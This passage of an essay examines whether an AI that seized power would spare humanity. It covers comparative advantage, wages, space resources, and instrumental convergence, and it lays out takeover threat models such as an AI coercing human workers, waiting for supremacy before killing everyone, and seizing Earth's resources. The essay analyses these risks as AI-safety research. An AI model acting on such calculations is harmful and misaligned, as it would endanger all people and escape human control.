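Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI that keeps a thousand unskilled workers, who wear head cameras and get its instructions through earpieces. Lee agreed that something like this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, although he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. He thought it would take tens of millions of people, because the leftover jobs are spread all over the world. If 1% of the work at a mine in Chile still requires a person, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra worries that if the number does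 drop to a few thousand or a few hundred, an AI could get by with a small group of coerced people or willing defectors.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she names the stages of this decline. She calls machines adequate in an industry once they can produce anything without human help, however slowly. They reach supremacy once production would rise if the people left, because dealing with them and feeding them takes more resources than their work adds. Chess computers passed this point some time ago, and a person working with one can now match the computer playing alone only by agreeing with every move it suggests.

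An AI that had reached adequacy across its whole supply chain could kill everyone and survive, but it would lose a lot by doing so, so it would have a selfish reason to wait until it reached supremacy. If Cotra is right that one stage tends to follow another within a few years, it wouldn't have to wait long.

### A repair crew and a cool planet

Some people expect that machines will always need humans. One suggestion is that an AI would keep people as a repair crew. A severe solar storm can send damaging currents through power lines, and some other disaster might disable machines in a way nobody anticipated. People would be a useful backup because they run on food, reproduce without factories and can fix things with hand tools, so they wouldn't fail for the same reasons as the machines.

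This argument is better than it sounds, because reducing even a remote risk can be worthwhile when the possible loss is enormous. The paperclip-making AI from earlier expects to make a trillion paperclips and could gain 960 by removing people. If keeping them lowered its chance of losing everything by one in a billion, they would be worth 1,000 paperclips to it, so it should keep them.

However, the AI could get the same insurance with fewer resources. A few thousand people could restart a power station as well as eight billion could. Spare robots, switched off in a shielded vault, might do it better and wouldn't need food. A crew clever and independent enough to rebuild the AI after a disaster could also refuse to, which makes people a strange backup for an AI that took over against their wishes. And once the AI had machines around other stars, no single storm could disable them all.

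The scientist James Lovelock thought machines would need the whole living world. He was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help keep the Earth fit for life. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings would soon think thousands of times faster than people. The Sun gets hotter as it ages, and living things offset some of the heating by helping to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Without them, Lovelock argued, the Earth would eventually become too hot for electronic life as well. He therefore expected the new beings to protect life on Earth and thought a war between machines and people unlikely.

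If he was right about the climate, his argument gives an AI much more reason to keep algae and forests than to keep people. Plants, plankton and soil microbes cool the planet, while people have lately been warming it. An AI trying to keep the Earth cool might prefer fewer people.

The AI could also stay cool in other ways, such as by putting sunshades in space or moving its machines somewhere colder. It would have plenty of time to do this, because the Sun brightens by only about 1% every hundred million years. Lovelock's argument works best for an AI that is stuck on Earth with roughly present technology, but he was describing minds far beyond our own.

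### Hot dogs and comparative advantage

Suppose, then, that an AI doesn't need people for anything. It might still gain by trading with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doesn't think this would save anyone, gives a clear example of the principle in his MIRI essay. Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is quicker at making both:

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Hours for 30 of each, alone | Hours with trade |
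|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, which takes 16 + 9 = 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries end up with 30 of each, and Freedonia has saved an hour even though it bought hot dogs from a country that is worse at making them.

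Trade helps both countries because they give up different amounts of one food to make the other. In the time it takes to make a hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5, so Sylvania has a comparative advantage in hot dogs. Trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog leaves both countries better off, and in the example they trade at 2.

If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both foods, it would still give up 2.25 buns for every hot dog, and the same trade would still save it some time. The principle appeals to people who worry about superintelligence because it seems to show that no gap in ability, however large, would make people useless.

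### What the example takes for granted

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares trading with leaving each other alone. A superintelligence would have more choices than that.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the example assumes all the workers will continue to exist. It covers only how to use Sylvania's 50 hours of labour, not whether the land and food that support the Sylvanians would be more useful if the Sylvanians were gone. He says horses could go to the glue factory after cars arrived because it isn't always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on.

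The example also assumes that neither country can take what the other has. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. Suppose annexing Sylvania's fields would save it six hours, and conquering Sylvania would take two. Conquest would then save four hours overall, and a Freedonia that cared only about hours would invade. It might also spare the Sylvanians but take their hot dogs without giving anything in return, like the slave-owner in Henry Thompson's model.

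Trade and conquest can go together, as they did in North America. Europeans traded with Native Americans for centuries, and the fur trade was profitable for both sides and made some Europeans rich. They still took Native land. They bought some of it but took far more by force or fraud, because they often wanted the land more than anything else its owners could sell them.

Trade is also only worthwhile if dealing with the other party takes less time than the trade saves. In the example, shipping the buns is free and the hot dogs are always edible. Freedonia gains only one hour, so it would do better to make its own hot dogs if haggling, inspecting them and guarding against poison took longer than that. People would be slow and unreliable suppliers by the standards of a superintelligence. They need instructions, make mistakes, go on strike and might sabotage the work. Making the AI faster doesn't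 change the ratio of buns to hot dogs, but it reduces the time the AI could save by trading, while dealing with people takes just as long.

Finally, nothing in the example guarantees that the Sylvanians earn enough to live on. An AI won't pay more for a job than it would cost to do the job itself. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a billionaire who would get $77 worth of pleasure from an Oreo. You can't sell him one for $77 if he can buy it more cheaply in a shop. So, leaving aside any other income, trade keeps a worker alive only if

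$$\text{worker's upkeep} + \text{cost of dealing with the worker} \le \text{AI's cost of doing the work itself}$$

Suppose an AI and a person can both produce designs and carry out repairs:

| | Designs | Or repairs | What one repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, in one machine-hour | 1,000 | 100 | 10 designs |
| Person, in one day | 1 | 5 | 0.2 designs |

The AI is vastly better at both designs and repairs, but the person has a comparative advantage in repairs, so both can gain by trading. If they trade 8 designs for each repair, the person does 5 repairs and gets 40 designs, which is 40 times what they could make alone in a day. The AI gives up 40 designs for repairs that would have taken it the time it needs to make 50.

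The person still starves on this wage. A human body uses about 100 watts, so it needs 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day, not counting the much larger amount of sunlight that crops need. Suppose the AI's computers use one kilowatt-hour per machine-hour and the AI can always build more of them, so only energy limits its output. It can turn a kilowatt-hour into 1,000 designs, so it won't sell a kilowatt-hour for fewer than that. The day's wage of 40 designs therefore buys 0.04 kilowatt-hours, or one-sixtieth of what the person needs. Even at 10 designs per repair, the most the AI would pay, the wage would cover only about a fiftieth.

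If the AI controls all the energy, it ends up with 10 more designs a day by trading with someone who feeds themselves somehow, but 2,350 fewer a day if it has to feed them in exchange for their work.

### Why scarce computing power might help

The economics writer Noah Smith has made the best-known case that people could keep earning a good living. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may someday be better than people at every conceivable task. He thinks most people might have well-paid jobs anyway, because computing power will be limited. Computing power used for bookkeeping can't also be used for cancer research. If cancer research is worth much more, it makes sense to leave the bookkeeping to people, even if they are slower, and to pay them well.

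Many readers objected that computing power keeps getting cheaper. Smith replied in the comments on his blog, Noahpinion, that they were confusing the physical cost of computing with its opportunity cost. An hour of computing might cost almost nothing to produce and still be too valuable to use for bookkeeping.

In the second worked example, the person could earn enough to live on if computers were scarce instead of energy. Suppose the AI can't build any more computers for now and has more energy than it can use, so it will sell a kilowatt-hour for 10 designs. The person's wage of 40 designs then buys 4 kilowatt-hours, which is more than the 2.4 they need. Both parties are as good at designs and repairs as before, but the wage is now enough because the AI is no longer short of the energy that people need to survive.

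So Smith's argument can work, and his critics are wrong if they think it fails just because AI is better and cheaper at everything. But it requires a lasting limit on computing power. If the AI can build more computers, it gives up no more than the resources needed to replace each hour of computing it uses on repairs. It will keep building as long as an extra computer is worth more than the energy and materials it uses, until the AI runs short of energy or materials, which people also need.

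Smith grants that his argument holds only if AIs aren't competing with people for the same scarce resources, and that people could be in trouble if they had to outbid AIs for farmland or for the energy that farm machinery uses. When he reposted the essay on Noahpinion two years later, he stressed that he had called plentiful, well-paid work possible, not certain. Human governments could reserve land and energy for people, but after a takeover no human government would have the power to do so.

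The software entrepreneur Steve Newman replied to Smith in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, accusing him of getting wrapped up in the beauty of the mathematics and forgetting that it depends on simplifying assumptions. The criticism is a little unfair to Smith, given his caveat about resources, but it applies to anyone who offers comparative advantage as proof that people are safe.

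### Wages below subsistence

People could trade with AIs and still starve if their wages fell below subsistence. Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that this could happen if AI can replace human workers in every task. Fears about automation have usually proved wrong over the past two centuries, and average wages have risen enormously. But earlier machines took over some tasks and made people more productive at others, while an AI that could do every job would leave no other tasks for people to do.

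A textbook formula shows one way in which wages could collapse. Let L be the amount of labour in the economy, counting AI workers as well as people, and let K be everything that workers need to work with, such as machines, land and energy. If total output is K to the power α times L to the power 1 − α, then a worker's wage is

$$w = (1 - \alpha)\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Economists often set α at about one-third. Suppose human workers earn $60,000 a year, and AI then multiplies the amount of labour a thousandfold while K stays the same. Each worker has a thousandth as much capital to work with, and the wage falls to a tenth, or $6,000. If labour grows a millionfold, the wage falls to a hundredth, or $600. That is about $1.64 a day, a little over half the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day.

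If K grew as fast as L, wages wouldn't fall. Factories and robots can multiply quickly, as Binder's figures suggest, and better technology could push wages up. The supply of land and sunlight on Earth can't grow in the same way, so a shortage of them is the most likely cause of permanently lower wages. How far wages would fall depends on how much land and sunlight matter to production, which nobody knows for an economy run by superintelligences.

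People with another source of income can survive a low wage. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below subsistence, yet make most people much better off. People earn money from investments too, and even a small share of a rapidly growing economy could be worth a fortune. Someone with a farm and a few solar panels could also stay out of the AI economy and trade with the neighbours, as people do now.

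This is the best economic case for optimism, but it depends on people keeping their property rather than on their being useful. After a takeover, people would still have legal title to their land, but no court or police force could enforce it. The AI would have to decide whether respecting their ownership was worth more to it than the land.

### Ants

People often respond to the idea of trading with a superintelligence by saying that we don't trade with ants. Grace wrote her essay to argue against this response. She suggests that ants could do jobs for us such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing away other insects and finding leaks inside walls. We couldn't take most of these services by force, because killing the ants would get us only some dirt and a few crumbs.

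She also works out what it might cost to hire ants. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day. That much sugar would cost around $3, which she raises to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. She estimates that a colony can move about 70 grams a day, based on how long one takes to strip a small carcass. She guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, so the ants could keep its floor clean for about $5 a day, compared with around $35 an hour for a human cleaner.

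Even a very simple deal with ants would help both sides, if we could explain it to them. They could leave the kitchen in return for a plate of honey in the garden, and we wouldn't have to poison them. Since an AI could explain such a deal to people, Grace thinks great power doesn't by itself make trade pointless, and that we shouldn't expect to become useless to AIs too soon, even if they take all power from us.

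Grace is right about the ants, and the slogan is a poor argument. But people would lack the advantage that makes ants worth hiring. Ants can get into cracks that people can't, and we have no idea how to build a robot ant that is as good and as cheap. Grace concedes that people may eventually have no such speciality, because AI systems will probably be able to do everything people can. She even wonders whether AIs will want to trade with ants for longer than with us.

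The honey deal also depends on our having a garden where the ants can live, which we would allow because we don't want to use every inch of it. Moving out of the way is the one service people could always offer a superintelligence, since it takes almost no effort and saves the AI from having to remove them. But if the AI wants the whole planet, people have nowhere to move to. Supporting them would also take resources for as long as the deal lasted, while killing them would take resources only once.

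### Horses

Horses lost their speciality, pulling carts, to engines, though they hadn't become any worse at it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from the online supplement to their book, that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. There were surely still jobs in which horses had a comparative advantage over engines, but too few of those jobs were worth the price of hay and a stable. Charles Dillon draws the general lesson in his essay *On comparative advantage and AGI*: no law of economics ensures that there are as many jobs as workers who want them, or that the jobs pay above any particular amount.

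Unlike horses, people can buy land, retrain for other work and vote to tax the machines that replace them. While people still run the world, these advantages could matter more than anything in the theory of trade. Even then, political power may depend partly on being useful. Binder observes that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that rulers who can live off oil revenue often ignore their people. Still, most such rulers let their people live, and some pay them generous benefits. But these rulers are human beings with relatives and a fear of revolution, and a superintelligence in firm control might have neither.

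Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't stay useful to a superintelligence because it could rearrange our matter and energy into a better trading partner. Horses were also safe from this, because nobody could turn a horse into a car. In the second worked example, a person does 5 repairs a day using 2.4 kilowatt-hours, and a machine could do 240 with the same energy.

A defender of trade could answer that people might be uniquely good at something an AI wants. They would certainly be uniquely good at providing human company or songs by human singers, but an AI that wants those already values people for their own sake, or something close to it. For any other kind of work, people would have to be the most useful thing a superintelligence could make from the resources that keep them alive. Horses faced a much easier test, and at most about a fifth of them survived the arrival of a better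 machine. Yudkowsky and Soares think the remaining horses are here mainly because people like them.

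## What it would cost to leave Earth alone

One argument is that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth because space has far more resources. Machines don't need the air, soil and mild weather that people depend on. In space they would have sunlight without nights or clouds, and plenty of room to get rid of their waste heat. An AI that could build factories on Mercury might find Earth an awkward place to work because of its water and people.

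The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that the Sun gives out about two billion times as much power as falls on Earth, the Milky Way about a hundred billion times as much as the Sun, and the reachable universe about a billion times as much as the Milky Way. The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a probe leaving now could reach before the expansion of space carries them away. Ord counts about 20 billion of them for a probe that travels at almost the speed of light.

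Earth is a tiny part of what an AI could have. But how much an AI would lose by leaving Earth alone depends heavily on whether it is short of energy, building material or time.

### Sunlight

An AI that wanted most of the Sun's energy would probably build a Dyson swarm, a set of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out how to make one from the planet Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface and use the power to mine material and launch it into space. The material becomes more collectors, which beam power back for more mining. The calculation assumes that each batch takes five years to process and put in place, that a third of the captured energy ends up as useful power, and that half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors. Because the power supply keeps growing,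 the process would use up Mercury in 31 years, with most of the material leaving in the last four. The swarm would then block Earth's sunlight unless the AI prevented it.

To spare Earth, the AI would have to let some light through. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, and Earth blocks a disc of that sphere. Its share is therefore

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{6{,}371\ \text{km}}{2 \times 149{,}600{,}000\ \text{km}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

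where R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. That is 4.5 parts in ten billion. In a year, the AI would give up as much energy as the Sun puts out in a seventieth of a second. Over the five billion years or so that the Sun has left, it would give up a little more than two years' output.

The AI would lose more sunlight than this if its collectors stayed in fixed positions, as very thin sheets could if the pressure of sunlight held them up. Earth orbits the Sun once a year, so a gap that lets light reach it in January would be in the wrong place by February. Fixed collectors would have to leave a whole ring clear to avoid ever shading Earth. A ring that extends an angle θ above and below the equator of a sphere covers a fraction sin θ of the surface. Here θ is Earth's radius divided by its distance from the Sun, so the ring covers about 4 parts in 100,000, which is 94,000 times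 as much as a gap that follows Earth.

Even this figure is too low for a swarm close to the Sun, because it treats the Sun as a point, when it is 109 times as wide as Earth. For people to see all of the Sun, collectors at Mercury's distance would have to leave a gap about 430,000 kilometres in radius, and the ring would cover about 0.7% of the sphere. But most of the light that came through would miss Earth, and the AI could catch it with more collectors beyond Earth's orbit, where they couldn't shade us.

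If the collectors can be steered, the swarm doesn't need to leave a ring open for sunlight to reach Earth. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, so collectors would sometimes pass between Earth and the Sun, but each one could turn edge-on as it did. In a swarm spread evenly at Mercury's distance, the average collector would have to do this for about seven minutes a year. The steering doesn't seem a large extra burden, since Armstrong and Sandberg already expect the swarm to need careful coordination to prevent collisions.

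Letting the light through wouldn't be enough to keep people alive, though. Collectors eventually turn the energy they capture into heat, which they have to give off as infrared radiation. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the version of Eliezer Yudkowsky's MIRI essay posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that Earth would by default receive about as much infrared from the swarm as it gets in sunlight. If the energy that Earth absorbs doubled, its absolute temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or 19%, which is nearly 50 °C. The AI would have to aim its waste heat elsewhere or put up a shield that blocks infrared. These measures might take few resources, but an AI that had lost interest in Earth wouldn't take them.

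### Rock

Earth has about 0.2% of the total mass of the solar system's planets, since Jupiter alone is 318 times as heavy. One LessWrong commenter compares this with the share of Earth's land that people set aside as national parks. Another replies that the comparison looks worse if you measure the land by value instead of area.

Value matters for planets too. Most of the mass of the planets is hydrogen and helium, which could be useful as fuel for nuclear fusion but can't make a computer or a paperclip. Earth's share of the rocky planets is much larger:

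| Planet | Mass (Earth = 1) | Share of the four rocky planets |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.055 | 3% |
| Venus | 0.815 | 41% |
| Earth | 1.000 | 51% |
| Mars | 0.107 | 5% |

Jupiter probably contains at least ten times Earth's mass in elements heavier than helium, but they are deep inside the planet, and its gravity is very strong. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, pulling Mercury apart takes as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes. The same calculation gives about a week for Earth and 170 years for Jupiter.

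Mercury would provide enough material for a Dyson swarm, so an AI that only wanted to collect sunlight wouldn't need Earth's rock. But an AI that wanted to turn the solar system into as many computers as possible would run out of rock much sooner, and leaving Earth alone would mean giving up half of the convenient supply. That loss would be small if the AI could use other stars, since Ord estimates that the reachable universe has between 10²¹ and 10²³ of them.

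### Living things

An AI could also burn the biosphere for energy. Nate Soares has suggested that a square metre of it holds about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to that area in a day, although he warned that he was recalling an old calculation and hadn't checked it.

Published figures make it possible to check. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Dry plant matter is roughly half carbon and releases about 18 million joules per kilogram when it burns, so the total is

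$$2 \times (5.5 \times 10^{14}\ \text{kg}) \times (1.8 \times 10^{7}\ \text{J/kg}) \approx 2 \times 10^{22}\ \text{J}$$

Spread over the whole planet, this comes to 39 million joules per square metre. The ground receives about 16 million joules of sunlight per square metre on an average day, after losses in the atmosphere, so the biosphere holds about 2.4 days' worth. Land has about 470 billion tonnes of the carbon on less than a third of the surface, so it holds about seven days' worth, and a dense forest would hold several times more. The figure Soares remembered is close enough if he meant land alone.

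Two or even ten days' worth of sunlight would be a small gain for the AI. Burning every plant, animal and microbe would release as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth in 32 hours. Once the AI had a Dyson swarm, it would collect that much in about 50 millionths of a second. People make up about 0.01% of the biosphere's carbon, so burning their bodies would release only as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in around 13 seconds.

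The oceans hold far better fuel. About one hydrogen atom in 6,500 is deuterium, a heavier form that can power fusion, and the deuterium in the sea could release nearly a billion times as much energy as the whole biosphere. An AI could extract it and put the rest of the water back. To keep people alive, it would have to fuse most of the deuterium away from Earth, because fusing it all here would release as much heat as Earth gets from about three million years of sunlight.

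The biosphere would therefore be worth burning mainly in the early days, when an AI had few power stations and was in a hurry.

### Time

An AI would start on Earth, where the existing mines, factories and power stations are. Keeping the planet fit for people would restrict how it could use these facilities. It couldn't strip all the farmland for ore or fill the air with poisonous fumes, and it would have to limit how much heat it produced.

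Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, which could become a problem quickly. If they ran on nuclear power and gave off heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, the planet would warm by about 0.6 °C directly, and perhaps two or three times as much once ice, clouds and water vapour had responded. That is about a hundred times humanity's present power use, which Ord puts at 12 trillion watts. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy might double in size about once a year. If its energy use started at today's level and doubled just as fast, it would reach the 1% mark in under seven years. The economy would then have to move into space, slow down, or make the planet uncomfortably hot for people.

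The delay from sparing people depends on how much early industry the AI gives up. Suppose industry keeps doubling at a steady rate, and the AI has only a fraction f of what it would have had without people to look after. It will reach any given size later by

$$\text{delay} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2 \frac{1}{f}$$

A delay can cost an AI galaxies, because the expansion of space is continually carrying them out of reach. Ord calculates that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, or about three galaxies. With industry that doubles once a year, the formula gives:

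| Early industry the AI keeps | Delay | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 weeks | About half of one |
| 50% | 1 year | About 3 |
| 1% | 6.6 years | About 20 |

The bottom row would apply if protecting people from heat limited the AI to a hundredth of the industry it could otherwise build, and it couldn't make up the difference in space. That probably overstates the delay, because the AI could start work on Mercury long before then. Faster growth would also shorten all the delays. If industry doubled every month, having only half as much would delay the AI by one month instead of one year.

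Sending out the probes would take hardly any time by comparison. Armstrong and Sandberg consider small self-copying probes, each with a 30-gram payload, that build whatever they need when they arrive. The probes could travel at 80% of the speed of light, use fusion rockets to slow down at their destination, and reach about 760 million galaxies. Launching two probes at each of these galaxies would take six hours of the Sun's output. If the AI left Earth its sunlight, the launch would take about ten millionths of a second longer.

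How much an AI would lose by waiting depends heavily on what it wants. One possibility is an AI that wants as much as possible of something and doesn't mind where in the universe it is. The reachable universe gives out about 10²⁰ times as much light as the Sun, so Earth's sunlight is only about 4.5 × 10⁻³⁰ of the total. A year's delay would lose this AI 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total, more than ten billion billion times as much. If sparing Earth delayed it by even a trillionth of a second, it would lose more from the delay than from giving up Earth's sunlight.

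The best reason to think an AI might burn the biosphere despite the poor return is that doing so could let it leave sooner. Leaving one day earlier would gain it about a hundredth of a galaxy on average, or billions of stars. But this reason applies only if the fire would speed up its departure. An AI that already had enough reactors and was waiting for its factories to finish something would gain nothing from burning a forest.

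An AI that cared only about the solar system would lose no galaxies by waiting. If it wanted to use all the light the Sun has left, it would lose one year of sunlight out of five billion for each year it waited, and leaving Earth its sunlight would lose it 2.3 years' worth of the Sun's output. Earth's sunlight would therefore be the larger loss unless sparing people delayed the swarm by more than 2.3 years. If the AI wanted a fixed amount of work done and could do it equally well next year, it would lose nothing by waiting.

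This would change if the AI were impatient. If it valued each year's results 1% less than the previous year's, starting a year late would lose it about 1% of the value of everything it could achieve, even if it never left the solar system. That loss is millions of times larger than the value it would get from Earth's sunlight.

Ord, writing about human civilisation, says a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by one part in five billion, and that even a million-year wait would lose only about 0.02% of the galaxies. The proportions barely change for slower probes, down to about 2% of the speed of light. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence would lose very little by going slowly for our sake. But in Ord's examples the civilisation gains something by waiting, such as faster ships or a lower risk of disaster, and an AI that waited so that people could live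 would need to gain something too.

He also assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating. The standard cosmological model predicts this, but he cautions that it isn't settled. If the expansion isn't accelerating, the limits he describes may not apply, and a delay might put far fewer galaxies out of reach.

### Cheaper ways to keep people alive

An AI that wanted people to survive wouldn't have to leave them the whole Earth. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies need 800 gigawatts, as Yudkowsky points out in the MIRI essay. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth, and 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's total output.

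Producing food would take more energy than that. If crops turn half a per cent of sunlight into something edible, feeding everyone takes 160,000 gigawatts, or about a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The other 99.9% warms the planet, drives the weather and feeds other living things. People depend on much of that for now, but a superintelligence might be able to replace it with machinery.

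A superintelligence could also move people into space habitats and take the Earth. A NASA design study in 1975 proposed a rotating settlement for 10,000 people that would weigh about 10 million tonnes, mostly shielding against radiation. At 1,000 tonnes per person, housing all 8 billion people would take 8 trillion tonnes of material. That is about a billionth of Earth's mass and less than the mass of Phobos, the larger of Mars's two moons. If each person had 30 kilowatts for crops, light and machinery, the habitats would use power equal to about one seven-hundredth of the sunlight Earth receives.

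An AI might still not do this. One LessWrong commenter distinguishes caring a little from caring enough, and imagines an AI willing to spend one dollar on your survival. The dollar wouldn't save you in an economy that is taking the Earth apart, because air, food and a safe place to live would be expensive products that somebody has to make. Habitats would also be hardest to provide early on, when the AI had the least industry to spare.

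Storing people as data would use almost no material. Armstrong and Sandberg take 100 terabytes as a reasonable estimate for the connections in one human brain. They also describe the densest storage they can reasonably imagine, a diamond that uses two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros and holds 5 × 10²² bits per gram. The amount of diamond needed for eight billion brains would be

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{9} \times 8 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bits}}{5 \times 10^{22}\ \text{bits per gram}} \approx 130\ \text{grams}$$

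Storing the connections in everyone's brains as densely as DNA stores information would take about 7 kilograms of material, though those connections may not be all that makes a person who they are. Running the minds would also take power, but perhaps not much. If a computer could run each mind on the 20 watts a real brain uses, everyone together would need 160 gigawatts, a fifth of what their bodies need now.

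The low cost of leaving Earth alone is therefore less reassuring than it seems. An AI with a slight wish for humanity to continue could satisfy it for much less, as with the diamond, and would have reason to choose the cheaper option unless it also cared about what people wanted.

### Bernard Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky answers the argument from space by comparing the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury goods billionaire. The essay puts Arnault's fortune at $170 billion. If Arnault gave you the same fraction of his fortune as Earth receives of the Sun's light, you would get $77.18. He could easily afford that, but his wealth alone is no reason to expect him to do it.

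The comparison refutes the claim that a sacrifice is worth making because it is small. Arnault would be slightly poorer without the $77, so he will keep it unless he would rather have something else. In the same way, a superintelligence that left a gap in its Dyson swarm would have slightly less energy for everything else it wanted. It would care that the gap faced Earth only if it had some reason to want light to reach Earth. Yudkowsky stresses that he is attacking only this step in the argument, and that he isn't saying Arnault has never done any good.

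He picked the cheapest part of the bill. The other costs look like this on the same scale:

| What the AI is short of | What it gives up by leaving Earth alone | Share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight in the solar system | 4.5 parts in ten billion | $77 |
| Rock in the solar system | About half | $86 billion |
| Light in the reachable universe | 4.5 × 10⁻³⁰ | Far less than a billionth of a cent |
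| Time to reach distant galaxies | One part in five billion per year of delay | $34 per year of delay |

A LessWrong commenter makes part of this point, complaining that Yudkowsky overstates how much the AI would lose by sparing Earth by a factor of about 10²⁰, because it would have the rest of the reachable universe. The commenter is right about the sunlight but not about the delay. Neither correction affects Yudkowsky's argument, because if Arnault doesn't care about a stranger at all, he has no more reason to give them a billionth of a cent than $77.

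Several commenters on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* reply that rich people do pay small sums for things they value slightly. One says that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, enough for more than a million gifts of $77, so anyone who predicted that such a rich man would give a little to the less fortunate would have been right. Another thinks he would probably spend $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

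Yudkowsky's answer is that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen. He could spend $77 on an expensive biscuit, but only if he wanted it. According to one commenter, an earlier version of the comparison used Bill Gates and said that he gives money away for his own purposes and won't give it to you in particular. The MIRI essay adds that even if Arnault spent $77 each on random things, he would run out of money before he had bought three billion of them. There are far more than three billion things he could buy, so yours would probably not be among them.

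This is right about an AI that doesn't care about people at all, but it understates how much wealth can matter to one that cares slightly. Someone with $100 to live on might feel sorry for you and still keep the $77, while a billionaire who felt no sorrier could hand it over without noticing. Similarly, an AI that cares only slightly could be more willing to spare us because the universe offers it so much else. Yudkowsky replies that an AI that cared wouldn't need the solar system to be large, since a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth would keep everyone alive. That works if the AI cares enough to give up much of what it has, but one that cares very little may need to be extremely rich before it will provide for people.

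The comparison also makes people sound like beggars. One commenter prefers a version in which you founded a company that earned $77 a year. Arnault took it over against your will, built it up until it earned $170 billion a year, and now has to decide whether to pay you a pension of $77 so that you don't starve. The commenter expects that the real Arnault and most other people would agree to the pension, because they would think he owed it to you. But the commenter concedes that this doesn't necessarily show what a superintelligence would do. It would know that it had taken the sunlight from people, but would leave them some only if that mattered to it.

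## Why an indifferent AI might not leave people alone

If an AI gets nothing from living people, V is zero in the test from the first section, and the AI spares them only if

$$K > A + R$$

An AI with no feelings about people would spare them only if it would lose more by removing them than it would gain by taking their resources and ending the danger they pose. The usual explanation for why it might act against them is that it would have other goals, and almost any goal would give it a use for what people have.

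### Why different goals lead to similar plans

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would try to improve themselves, protect themselves, stop others from tampering with their goals, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that an AI will have them unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

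Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Under this thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's list is much like Omohundro's, but he thought the word "drive" wrongly suggested an inner urge. For example, people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, but nobody would call that a drive.

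Resources are on the list because an advanced AI could turn matter and energy into almost anything. It could build computers if it wanted digits of pi, or factories if it wanted paperclips. Bostrom argues that even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the galaxy to build defences for the planet and computers to work out how best to run it. Each addition might do very little good, but self-copying probes would let the AI expand with so little effort that even a small benefit would be reason enough.

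He allows for exceptions. An agent with poor technology might use more resources to expand than it would gain, and one that arrived late might find that others had already taken everything.

### A universe divided into regions

Wanting resources in general doesn't mean taking the ones people live on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to work out when an agent would take those too. They divide the universe into regions, and at each step the agent chooses what to do in each one. Its actions can use up resources, produce them, or both. Technology counts as a resource as well as matter and energy. At the end, the agent gives the state of each region a score and adds up the scores:

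$$U = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + \dots + U_n(s_n)$$

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives that region the same score whatever happens there. If the agent is indifferent to Earth, nothing it does on Earth can change its total score directly, so its only reason to act there is to get resources for use elsewhere.

The paper defines a cheap lunch as a plan that returns all the resources it borrows and produces something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. The first result is that if Earth offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent's best plan leaves idle, at least one of the agent's best plans takes something from Earth. This result is weak because leaving Earth alone might be equally good. The second, stronger result is that if resources from Earth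 would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best plans take something from Earth.

For example, suppose an agent wants as much energy as possible, doesn't care what happens on Earth, and could get 10 units of energy there:

| Energy in space | Cost of taking Earth's 10 units | Total if it leaves Earth alone | Total if it takes them | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
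| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,009 | Takes them |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,009 | Takes them |
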